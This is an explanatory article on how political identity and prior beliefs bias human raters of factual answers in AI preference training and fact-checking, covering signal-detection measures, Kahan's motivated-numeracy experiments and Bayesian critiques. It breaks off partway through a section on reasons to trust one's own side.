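# Political identity and the people who rate factual answers: how far judgments of correctness on contested topics follow group loyalty, and what expertise changes

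## What raters of factual answers do, and how political bias in their ratings is measured

AI companies pay people, called raters, to judge whether their systems' answers are correct, and fact-checking projects pay raters to judge claims by politicians and news sites. Many of the questions have no political side. Others are contested factual questions, such as whether a gun law lowered crime or how far human activity warms the climate. Evidence can bear on these questions, but political groups disagree about the answers.

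On a contested question, a rater may know which answer their own side prefers before reading any evidence. Political identity is a person's sense of belonging to a party, an ideological camp or a group with shared values. An answer is congenial to a rater if it favours their political side's position, and uncongenial if it goes against that position. Researchers have repeatedly found that people accept congenial claims more readily, but they disagree about what causes the difference and whether skill and expertise shrink or enlarge it.

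### The rating task

An AI system might be asked whether a state's law on background checks for gun buyers lowered its homicide rate, and answer that it did, citing a study. In the simplest form of the rating task, a rater reads the question and the answer and marks the answer correct or incorrect. In another form, the rater also sees a second answer, which says the law made no difference, and chooses between the two. Depending on the instructions, raters look things up or judge from memory.

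*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that searches the web and cites what it finds, describes one version of the comparison task. The rater reads the question and the first answer, rates how trustworthy the answer's references are, and marks each claim for its relevance and for how well it is supported. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compares the two on several counts, such as unsupported information and coherence, and gives an overall rating on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A comparison took about ten minutes on average. When marking support, raters judged only whether each claim had a reliable reference behind it or was common knowledge. OpenAI did not require them to research whether an answer was true, because that "would have been difficult and subjective".

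That rule does little to settle the gun-law question. Both answers may cite a study, and the rating then depends on which study or institute the rater finds reliable. Politics can influence that judgment too. When OpenAI tested its model against answers written by people, it instead told raters to say which answer was more factually accurate and to use a search engine for any claim that was not obvious to them.

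For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters score each answer from 1 to 7, answer yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and rank all the answers to a prompt from best to worst. The instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) define a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead. In one of their examples, which is political, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise rather than reply that the matter is unclear. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first while it collected training data, but in the final tests it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more for most tasks.

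These raters were mostly well educated. WebGPT's 56 contractors usually had a degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a voluntary survey, about nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The published survey results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not political views. A degree also doesn't make someone a specialist in the question they are rating. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had told GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, not to let raters skip prompts outside their expertise. The raters assessed Gemini's answers for truthfulness, among other things, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*.

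Such ratings feed into preference training, which adjusts an AI model towards the answers that raters, or a model of their ratings, score higher. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took rankings of four to nine answers per prompt and broke each into pairs, up to 36 for nine answers. It used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score and tends to score the answer a rater preferred higher. It then had InstructGPT answer about 31,000 prompts and adjusted it towards the answers that the reward model scored highly. A bias in the ratings can therefore affect answers that no rater saw. Developers also use ratings to test finished models, as OpenAI did with WebGPT. In fact-checking, raters judge more claims than professionals have time for. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues point out in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022) that these judgments often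 become training data for automatic classifiers.

Politics is only one of the things that can distort these ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise and fatigue as sources of variation, and includes a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors. Even with a paid trial period and detailed instructions, WebGPT's raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Random disagreement tends to cancel out when a project collects enough ratings, but a bias that many raters share does not, so researchers need a way to measure it separately from ordinary error.

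### Motivated reasoning, group loyalty and prior belief

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account from social psychology, distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People who want accuracy use the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a certain conclusion use those they consider most likely to produce it. Kunda also argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A rater who dislikes gun control, for example, needs something to object to in a study, such as a small sample or a missing comparison state, to reject it comfortably.

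Cultural cognition is the theory that people form beliefs about risks and facts to fit the values of their group. It grew out of the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky advanced in 1982. According to that earlier theory, people notice dangers when doing so supports their preferred way of life. People with individualistic values, who think well of commerce and industry, tend to doubt that industry does serious environmental harm, while people with egalitarian values, who already suspect industry of producing inequality, find that claim easy to believe.

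In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) combined this theory with work on motivated reasoning to explain why white men fear various risks less than women and members of minorities do. They proposed that the gap came from white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who dismissed dangers that called into question activities central to their identity. In a study of 1,800 people, cultural worldviews interacted with gender and race in patterns that fitted the proposal. They called this process identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group.

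A prior belief is what a rater already thought likely before seeing the answer or the evidence. The notion comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the revision of a starting probability. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose a study finding fewer homicides is twice as probable if the background-check law works as if it does nothing. A rater who gave the law a 20% chance of working should now say 33%, and one who started at 80% should say 89%. Both used the study in the same way, with no wish to protect a group, but they would still rate the AI system's answer differently.

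The last concept is the reference answer, which is the answer researchers treat as correct when they score ratings. For political claims they usually take it from professional fact-checkers. Draws and colleagues started with 180 statements that experts had already labelled. PolitiFact, an American site whose six grades run from "pants on fire" to "true", supplied 120 of them, and the fact-checking service of the Australian broadcaster ABC supplied the other 60. On a contested question the reference answer can be uncertain or wrong, and then a rater who knows better gets a lower score. Every measure of political bias described below has this weakness.

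### Why percent correct hides political bias

In a hypothetical example, a rater judges 400 answers on gun policy, 200 that fit the rater's politics and 200 that go against them. According to the reference answers, each group contains 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. In the group that fits their politics, the rater accepts 80 of the correct answers and 50 of the incorrect ones. In the other group, the rater accepts 50 of the correct answers and 20 of the incorrect ones.

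| | Congenial answers | Uncongenial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 50% |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 50% | 20% |
| Percent correct | 65% | 65% |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.42 | +0.42 |

The rater judges 130 of the 200 congenial answers correctly, accepting 80 correct answers and rejecting 50 incorrect ones. The rater also judges 130 of the 200 uncongenial answers correctly, but by accepting 50 correct answers and rejecting 80 incorrect ones. Accuracy is therefore 65% on both sides, which doesn't reveal that the rater accepted 130 congenial answers and only 70 uncongenial ones. An incorrect congenial answer was as likely to be accepted as a correct uncongenial one. The two accuracy scores match because leniency towards one side causes as many errors as severity towards the other.

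The match also depends on the even split between correct and incorrect answers. If 90 in every 100 answers were correct, the same habits would yield 77% on the congenial side and 53% on the uncongenial side. If 90 in every 100 were incorrect, the two figures would swap, and the rater would look like a better judge of the opposing side's claims than of their own. Draws and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Raters overestimated the truth of statements in general, and of congenial ones slightly more than the rest, so the average rater judged other parties' statements more accurately than those of their own party. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, gives the general reason to distrust the single figure, which is that accuracy mixes the ability to tell true claims from false ones with a tendency to answer "true" or "false"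 whatever the claim.

### Truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and partisan bias

Signal detection theory measures a rater's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones separately from their willingness to accept answers. Psychologists developed it to study how people pick a signal out of noise, and it applies to any yes-or-no judgment about two classes of things. For factual answers, the theory assumes that each answer seems convincing to the rater to some degree. Correct answers form one bell curve along that scale, and incorrect answers form another, centered a little lower and, in the standard model, equally wide. The rater accepts every answer that seems more convincing than a cut-off.

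Truth sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. It shows how well the rater tells correct answers from incorrect ones. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the midpoint between the curves, and so shows how convincing an answer must seem before the rater marks it correct. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, compute both from the shares of answers that a person accepts:

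d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of incorrect answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct answers accepted) + z(share of incorrect answers accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in units of its standard deviation. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) = 0. Because 80% of the curve lies below the point 0.84, z(0.80) = 0.84, and by symmetry z(0.20) = −0.84. A negative c marks a lenient rater and a positive c a strict one. Partisan bias is a lower threshold for congenial answers than for uncongenial ones:

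partisan bias = c for uncongenial answers − c for congenial answers

For the invented rater, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 on the congenial side and 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 on the uncongenial side, so the rater tells correct from incorrect answers equally well on both. The threshold is −½ × (0.84 + 0) = −0.42 on the congenial side and −½ × (0 − 0.84) = +0.42 on the uncongenial side. Partisan bias is the difference between the two thresholds, 0.42 − (−0.42) = 0.84, which is as large as d′. A rater who accepted 80% of correct and 50% of incorrect answers on both sides would have the same d′ but a partisan bias of zero, because they would be equally lenient on both.

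Without the bias, and with an unchanged d′, the invented rater would have a threshold of zero on both sides and would be right about 66% of the time. The lean lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, which a quality check based on percent correct is unlikely to catch. It matters far more when the rater compares two answers, as in preference training, where these choices shape the reward model. Under the model, a rater with the same lean picks the correct answer 50% of the time when it is uncongenial and the incorrect one is congenial, and about 88% of the time when the reverse is true. An unbiased rater of equal ability would pick the correct answer about 72% of the time in both cases.

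Gawronski and colleagues contrast their definition with that of the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, for whom partisan bias meant poorer discernment of truth among congenial claims than among uncongenial ones. Under that definition, the invented rater has no bias, because d′ is the same for both kinds of claim. The choice of definition therefore settles some disputes before anyone collects data, so it helps to check which quantity a study reports.

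Gawronski and colleagues showed each participant 60 headlines, 15 for each combination of true or false with a Democratic or Republican slant. Participants in one group judged, as best they knew, whether each headline's claim was true or false. With 15 headlines per combination, the estimates for a single person are coarse. Accepting 13 true headlines instead of 12 moves c by about 0.13. If someone accepts all 15 or none, z has no finite value, so the researchers replace a share of 0 with 1/30 and a share of 1 with 29/30. The firmest results are therefore averages over many people. Conditions also differ from paid AI rating. The whole session took 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves at most 15 seconds per headline, while WebGPT's raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison.

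When raters use a graded scale, researchers often subtract the reference answer from the rating. Draws and colleagues converted ratings and expert labels to −1, 0 and 1, so a rater who calls a false statement true has an error of +2. The average signed error measures a tendency to believe too much or too little, and the average absolute error measures how far off the ratings are in either direction. Unlike d′, neither average isolates the ability to tell true from false, and both assume that the steps of the scale are equal.

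Signal detection measures are now common in research on political claims. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* applies them to politicians' statements, and the meta-analysis *Susceptibility to online misinformation* applies them to 256,337 true-or-false judgments by 11,561 people. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "myside bias" for what Gawronski and colleagues call partisan bias, and extends it to people's views on matters other than party politics.

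### What causes the shift, and what expertise does to it

The cause of a difference in c cannot be inferred from its value. A rater who demands more of uncongenial answers can produce the same numbers as one who finds those answers, correct and incorrect alike, less convincing. Hubeny and colleagues give two explanations that fit either case. Motivated reasoning, including the wish to protect one's social identity, could produce the shift, and so could strong prior beliefs in a rater with no such wish. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* adds the possibility that each side knows different facts. Raters may also answer expressively, giving ratings that support their side but that they do not fully believe. Anyone who relies on such ratings needs to know the cause first, because better sources may help a rater who lacks knowledge but do little for one who is defending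 a group.

Expertise can change a rater's truth sensitivity without changing their partisan bias, because the two can move independently. If training doubled the invented rater's d′ to 1.68 and left the two thresholds where they were, percent correct would rise from 65% to 78% on both sides, but the partisan bias would still be 0.84. Expertise might also pull the two thresholds together, as employers of expert raters presumably hope, or push them further apart. Kahan (2017) argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that on issues bound up with group identity, the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarized. His claim concerns general skill in reasoning about science, of which the most studied part is numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers. It may not extend to subject expertise, meaning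 training and experience in the field a question belongs to. A criminologist who rates the gun-law answer may not behave like a layperson who is good with numbers.

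## The view that raters protect their group, and that skill makes it worse

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues argue that people disagree about climate change or gun laws mainly because positions on those topics have become signs of group membership, and that general reasoning skill deepens the disagreement. They developed this account as an alternative to an older explanation, which they call the science comprehension thesis. It holds that the public misreads the evidence because it knows too little science and relies too much on quick, intuitive judgment. If that explanation is right, people of opposite politics should agree more as they get better at reasoning, and a company could reduce political bias by hiring more capable raters.

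### Why a wrong belief can be worth having

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) point out in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* that an ordinary person's belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, and neither does anything that person does as a voter or consumer. But the same belief can matter a good deal among friends and colleagues. Kahan and colleagues imagine a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who expresses worry about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Coworkers might well shun either of them. Being wrong about the climate does neither of them any harm, so each is better off believing what the people around them believe.

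Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this behaviour expressively rational because people benefit from expressing loyalty to their group through their beliefs. But it does great harm when everyone does it, because society is then slow to agree on dangers that threaten all its members. No individual can fix this by changing their own mind, and anyone who tries still suffers socially for breaking with the group.

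Kahan and colleagues regard identity-protective cognition as an unconscious defence, so people need not be aware they are doing it. Knowing the group's position takes little knowledge, since most people can tell what their friends think about guns. Finding evidence for that position, or explaining away evidence against it, is harder, and a grasp of science and numbers helps. The argument therefore implies that the most capable members of opposing groups will disagree most.

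Kahan and colleagues limit the claim to a small set of questions. They expect skilled people to use their skill to get closer to the truth on questions that do not divide Americans along political lines, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

Paid rating also differs from the situation the argument describes, because the rater's friends never see the ratings and a rater who makes too many mistakes may lose the work. The argument applies to raters only if people carry the habit of protecting their group from social life into private work. That is plausible because the habit is unconscious, but Kahan and colleagues studied members of the public, not raters.

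### Cultural values and concern about climate change

To test the argument, Kahan's group has usually classified people by cultural values rather than party, using two scales taken from the cultural theory of risk. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale measures whether people think authority should follow rank and fixed social roles or society should reduce such differences. Agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" counts towards hierarchy. The individualism–communitarianism scale measures whether they think people should look after themselves without interference or society should secure everyone's welfare, even at some cost to personal choice.

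The two scales combine to give four worldviews. Kahan's group expects hierarchical individualists to play down environmental and technological risks and egalitarian communitarians to stress them. On abortion or compulsory psychiatric treatment, it expects the main conflict to be between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists.

In January 2010, Kahan and colleagues gave a short version of these scales to 1,540 American adults and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). Hierarchical individualists gave an average rating of 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians 7.4. The groups were not far apart politically. The average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet their ratings differed by more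 than party and ideology would predict even between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats, so a study that records only party may understate how much group values divide people.

The same participants answered eight questions on basic science and fourteen numeracy problems. One problem asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five, and only 12% of the sample got it right. As combined scores on the two tests rose, concern about climate change rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). If poor reasoning caused the division over climate, the two groups should have moved closer together. The gap over nuclear power also widened, although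 people in both groups worried less as their scores rose.

The widening was modest. The published coefficients imply that the gap over climate was about a fifth larger among people who scored one standard deviation above average than among those who scored one below. Cultural values alone accounted for nearly 30% of the variation in concern, and allowing their influence to grow with skill explained only a fraction of a percentage point more. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that skill doesn't close the gap than that skill widens it. A survey also cannot show how people arrive at their beliefs, and Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

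### Who counts as an expert

People may come to hold their group's beliefs through their choice of whom to trust. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked about 1,500 American adults whether invented book authors with impressive academic credentials were knowledgeable and trustworthy experts. The books were about global warming, nuclear waste disposal or laws that let people carry concealed guns, and participants imagined that a friend was thinking of reading one. Some participants read an excerpt in which the author called the risk high, and others read one in which the same author called it low.

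When the author wrote that global warming was real and caused by humans, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When the same author downplayed the danger, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. The groups divided in similar ways over nuclear waste and guns. People on both sides could therefore believe that they respected science and that the real experts agreed with them.

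WebGPT's raters made a similar judgment when they decided whether a claim's reference was reliable. But the experiment does not settle whether loyalty is the reason, because someone who is already sure that warming is harmless has grounds to doubt an author who claims the opposite, even without a group to protect.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

Kahan and colleagues tested whether politics changes how people read evidence they are shown, using a problem that has a right answer. In spring 2013, the polling firm YouGov gave the problem to 1,111 American adults, of whom 36% called themselves Democrats, 28% Republicans and 30% independents. Participants also took a numeracy test, on which they got 3.7 problems right on average, and reported their party and ideology. The researchers combined party and ideology into a single political scale and called the people on either side of its average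 liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. They used this scale rather than the cultural ones to make comparison with other research easier, and reported that the cultural scales gave the same kind of result, only stronger.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the problem. Two versions described a new cream for skin rashes. Researchers had counted how many patients got better or worse over two weeks, both among those given the cream and among those not given it. The other two versions described a city government that was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. Researchers had counted how many cities saw crime rise or fall over the next year, both among those that had recently passed such a ban and among those that had not. The participant then chose between two statements, for instance that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall than cities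 without one, or that they were more likely to see it rise.

Yu and Opfer (2024), who reused the problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the counts for the version in which the ban comes out well:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

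The right method is to compare the shares of cities where crime rose. Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with a ban (74.8%) and in 107 of 128 without one (83.6%), so cities with a ban were less likely to see crime rise. A hasty reader may conclude that bans raise crime because it rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75, but that comparison leaves out the cities without a ban. Another may reach the same conclusion because 223 is more than 107, but that comparison ignores the different number of cities in each group.

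Kahan and colleagues chose the counts so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. For the opposite version, they kept the numbers and swapped the column headings, so that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75. Both shortcuts suggest that the ban worked, but crime rose in 25.2% of cities with a ban and only 16.4% of those without. The skin-cream versions used the same numbers and the same swap.

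The shares differ by only 8.8 percentage points. With this many cities, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twenty. Cities that pass a ban may also differ from other cities in ways that affect crime. A careful reader could therefore doubt that the ban had any effect. But the statements to choose from were only about which cities were more likely to see crime rise or fall, and the table is enough to answer that.

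### Accuracy by numeracy, topic and side

Across all four versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong statement, which is worse than guessing. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream table, as expected. Among those in the top half of the numeracy scores, 48% read it correctly, compared with 75% of those in roughly the top tenth, who got seven or more problems right. Only 57% of that highest-scoring group read the gun ban table correctly.

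Kahan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of numeracy and politics. Their published coefficients imply roughly the following chances of a correct reading for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the average on the political scale.

| Version and reader | 3 numeracy problems right | 7 numeracy problems right |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cream, both sides and both versions averaged | 31% | 64% |
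| Gun ban, data favour the ban: liberal Democrats (congenial) | 40% | 72% |
| Gun ban, data favour the ban: conservative Republicans (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% |
| Gun ban, data go against the ban: conservative Republicans (congenial) | 63% | 86% |
| Gun ban, data go against the ban: liberal Democrats (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% |

People who got seven problems right were much more likely than those who got three to read the skin cream data correctly, and the same was true of the gun ban data when the correct reading was congenial to their politics. Kahan and colleagues put the gain on the gun ban data at 32 percentage points for liberal Democrats and 21 for conservative Republicans, though their simulated figures differ from the table by a point or two. When the correct reading was uncongenial, the gains were only 11 and 3 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

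The conclusion about polarization comes from comparing how the two sides read the same table. Among the less numerate, the side whose position the data favoured was more likely to read it correctly, by 25 percentage points on average. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. That 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true figure could be as small as 4. On the skin cream question, politics made no meaningful difference at either level of numeracy.

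The acceptance thresholds show a similar pattern, with more partisan bias among the more numerate. According to the table, liberal Democrats with seven problems right accept the claim that the ban lowers crime 72% of the time when the data support it and 54% of the time when they do not, which gives a c of about −0.34. For conservative Republicans the shares are 20% and 14%, and c is about 0.96. Partisan bias is the difference between the two values of c, about 1.3, compared with about 0.7 for people with three problems right. The more numerate also had higher truth sensitivity, because the less numerate were misled by the counts so often that their d′ is below zero.

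Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to when people stop thinking. A numerate liberal Democrat who sees that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban finds this first impression unwelcome, works out the shares and discovers that cities with a ban did better. With the headings swapped, the same person finds the first impression welcome and stops there, with the wrong answer. Less numerate people may also want to check an unwelcome impression, but they are less able to work out the right answer.

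The researchers also reject the idea that participants ignored the table and voted with their party. If they had, the researchers argue, the less numerate would have done as well as the more numerate on data that favoured their side, and they did not. So party voting can't be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. People who got three numeracy problems right read gun data that favoured their side correctly about half the time, while people with the same score read the skin cream data correctly 31% of the time. Some of those given the gun data probably did skip the table and pick the answer they already favoured.

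To the researchers' surprise, people of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it went against the ban than when it favoured it. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected such a ban to be ineffective. If so, beliefs about gun laws shaped the readings alongside politics, which fits the rival view that prior belief explains much of the bias. The experiment did not separately measure how much participants feared for their standing in a group. Each person also read only one table, so the results show bias on average but not which individuals were biased.

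### What this predicts for raters

The view predicts that, on contested questions, paid raters will reject some correct answers because they conflict with their group's views and accept some incorrect ones because they fit those views. It also predicts that raters who reason well will disagree along political lines more than weaker reasoners do. Selecting for general ability would then improve ratings on most topics but widen the political split on a few. A company that screens applicants with neutral problems like the skin-cream table would not detect this, because the applicants who pass most easily are the ones expected to differ most over guns.

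Suppose an AI answer about a gun law cites raw counts where it should have compared rates. Under this mechanism, a capable rater who dislikes the conclusion is likely to check the figures and catch the mistake, while an equally capable rater who likes it may approve the answer after one reading. The experiment tested a similar situation, in which the mistake was also easy to make and took some skill to find.

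The prediction about correct answers that look correct has less support. All four versions of the table in the numeracy experiment misled at first sight, so no participant faced uncongenial data that a quick reading would have got right. A suspicious rater who checks a correct answer may simply confirm it. To reject it, the rater would have to use their skill to build an objection, for instance that the sample was small or the source biased. Kahan and colleagues think capable people do this, and the study of invented experts suggests how, but the numeracy experiment doesn't show it.

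### What evidence would count against it

The clearest evidence against the view would be a political gap that narrows as skill rises, as the science comprehension thesis predicts. A gap that stayed the same size would count only against the claim that skill makes matters worse. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results so far. Yu and Opfer, for example, found that numeracy amplified bias when they classified people by their prior attitude to gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity.

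The distinction between attitude and identity matters for the claim that raters protect their group. If people with the same prior belief read the evidence alike whatever their group, loyalty would explain little. The view also assumes that raters lose nothing by being wrong, which can be tested. Raters who stand to lose money for mistakes should show less bias, although it is unclear from the view how much money would outweigh a lifelong habit.

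Kahan and colleagues expect bias only where a fact has become a badge of group membership, so a defender of the view could explain away any question that shows no bias by saying the fact was not yet a badge. A fair test has to rule out this defense. Researchers can do so by using opinion surveys to choose the contested questions beforehand and by adding neutral questions for comparison, as Kahan and colleagues did with the skin cream. An equally large political gap on the neutral questions would point to some difference between the groups other than loyalty.

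Kahan and colleagues accept that some people may have a disposition that protects them from this kind of reasoning. They believe it is rare and distinct from numeracy or knowledge of science, so tests of those skills would not identify such people. They also expect nearly everyone to reason well once a question is no longer tied to group identity. Professional training is a separate matter. In a later study, Kahan found that judges largely set their politics aside when deciding legal problems.

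## The view that raters differ in prior beliefs, effort or candour rather than in loyalty

Raters of opposite politics can disagree about an answer even if none of them is acting out of group loyalty. Kahan's critics in psychology, political science and philosophy accept that people believe congenial claims more readily, but they doubt that loyalty is the main reason. Raters may instead start from different beliefs, fail to think the question through, or give ratings they don't mean. More than one of these explanations can apply, even to the same rater, but each calls for a different remedy.

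### How a rater can reason correctly and look biased

Suppose a rater thinks it 80% likely that a state's background-check law lowered homicides. An AI system's answer cites a study the rater doesn't know, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance the study is reliable. In this simplified example, a reliable study always reports the truth, and an unreliable one is equally likely to report either result.

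The study might find that the law worked because it is reliable and the law did work, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. It might also be unreliable and have landed on that result by chance, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After reading the result, the rater should therefore put the chance that the study is reliable at:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.62

If the study instead found that the law did nothing, it can be reliable only if the rater is wrong about the law, which the rater thinks 20% likely. That combination has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the chance result still has a probability of 0.25:

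0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) = 0.29

The rater should therefore trust the study about twice as much when it agrees with them as when it disagrees. A second rater, who thinks the law only 20% likely to have worked, should reach the same two figures in reverse. The calculation also gives the probability each should then assign to the law having worked.

| | Rater who starts at 80% | Rater who starts at 20% |
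|---|---|---|
| Trust in the study if it finds that the law worked | 62% | 29% |
| Trust in the study if it finds that the law did nothing | 29% | 62% |
| Belief in the law after a study that finds it worked | 92% | 43% |
| Belief in the law after a study that finds it did nothing | 57% | 8% |

If a company asked both raters whether the study was a reliable source, they would give opposite answers, and each would give the other's answer if the study had found the reverse. Neither rater has done anything wrong or wants to reach a particular conclusion, though the pattern looks like bias. They also learn the same amount from the study. A finding that the law worked is three times as probable if it did work (0.75) as if it did not (0.25), so both raters triple their odds that it worked. The gap between their probabilities shrinks from 60 percentage points to 49.

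A rater can therefore distrust a study and still learn from it. The rater who starts at 80% thinks an unwelcome study is probably unreliable, yet falls to 57% after reading it and would fall to 31% after a second, independent study with the same result. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, cite an early experiment by Kunda with a similar result outside politics. Women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They judged the research more harshly than men and women who drank little coffee did, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk by a large amount.

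*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that scientists also judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. The effect appeared both in a test of advanced graduate students in the sciences and in a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. Among the students, it depended on how strong those beliefs were. The calculation above would predict this, because a rater who starts at 50% should trust a study equally whatever it finds.

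### Why comparing Democrats with Republicans cannot separate the explanations

According to Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), experiments on politically motivated reasoning usually follow one of two designs. In outcome switching, researchers keep a study's method the same but vary whether its conclusion is congenial to the participant, as Kahan and colleagues did by swapping the headings on their table of gun-control data. In party-cue designs, researchers attribute the same information to a source on the participant's own side or the other side. Either design can show an effect of political motivation only if changing the conclusion or the source changes nothing else that affects people's reasoning.

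Tappin and colleagues argue that when researchers switch a result so that it goes against someone's party, it usually goes against that person's specific beliefs as well. Democrats and Republicans, for example, have usually come across different information about guns and hold different beliefs about them.

Differences in prior belief can produce the same ratings as group loyalty. Suppose every Democrat in an experiment starts out 80% confident in the gun law, every Republican starts out 20% confident, and nobody cares about party. Researchers randomly choose which finding each person sees and ask how reliable the study is. Democrats give the supportive study 62% and the unsupportive one 29%, and Republicans do the reverse, as researchers would expect if people were protecting their groups. Random assignment can't separate the two explanations, because it determines which finding a participant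 reads but not the participant's party or anything that comes with it.

A neutral question, like the one about skin cream, doesn't separate loyalty from prior belief either. Few people belong to a group with a position on an invented cream, and few have a prior belief about it, so a political gap that appears over guns and disappears over the cream fits both explanations.

Researchers can first measure what participants believe about gun laws, then compare people who hold the same belief. This helps, but one or two questions will not capture everything that affects the judgment, such as which universities or institutes a person trusts. If group loyalty produced the beliefs, this comparison would also remove part of the effect that the researchers wanted to find.

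Loyalty and prior beliefs can lead people to respond in the same way, a problem that the literature calls observational equivalence and that the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath, among others, have written about. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, give one reason the problem is hard to solve. People who are confident of something because they want it to be true respond to new information in much the same way as people who are confident because of what they have learned. To tell whether a person responded correctly, researchers also need to know how strong the information was, and real news stories and studies don't come with a measure of their strength. Cleaner tests supply information of known reliability, or give people equal knowledge and vary only their political stake in it.

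### Reasons to trust one's own side

Raters often have no opinion about the claim in an answer, but they usually have one about its source. Two raters might both think it 50% likely that the gun law worked, then read a study from a left-leaning institute that finds it did and one from a right-leaning institute that finds it did not. Each rater gives their own side's institute an 80% chance of being reliable and the other side's a 20% chance. By the same arithmetic as before, a study from the trusted institute multiplies the odds by 9 in the direction of its finding, and one from the distrusted institute by only 1.5. The left-leaning rater ends up 86% sure that the law worked, and the right-leaning rater 14% sure.

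Several philosophers have argued that trust of this kind can be reasonable. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024), published in *Social Epistemology*, combines their arguments into an account based on people's wish to be accurate. It starts from the idea that people look for sources that are likely to know the truth and to mean them well. Neil Levy argues that people have less reason to deceive those who share their values. Regina Rini argues that a person's party reveals their values, so from a voter's own point of view a fellow partisan tends to be right on moral and political questions. Maxime Lepoutre adds that members of a social group run into particular laws, prices and obstacles, and so know things that outsiders don't.

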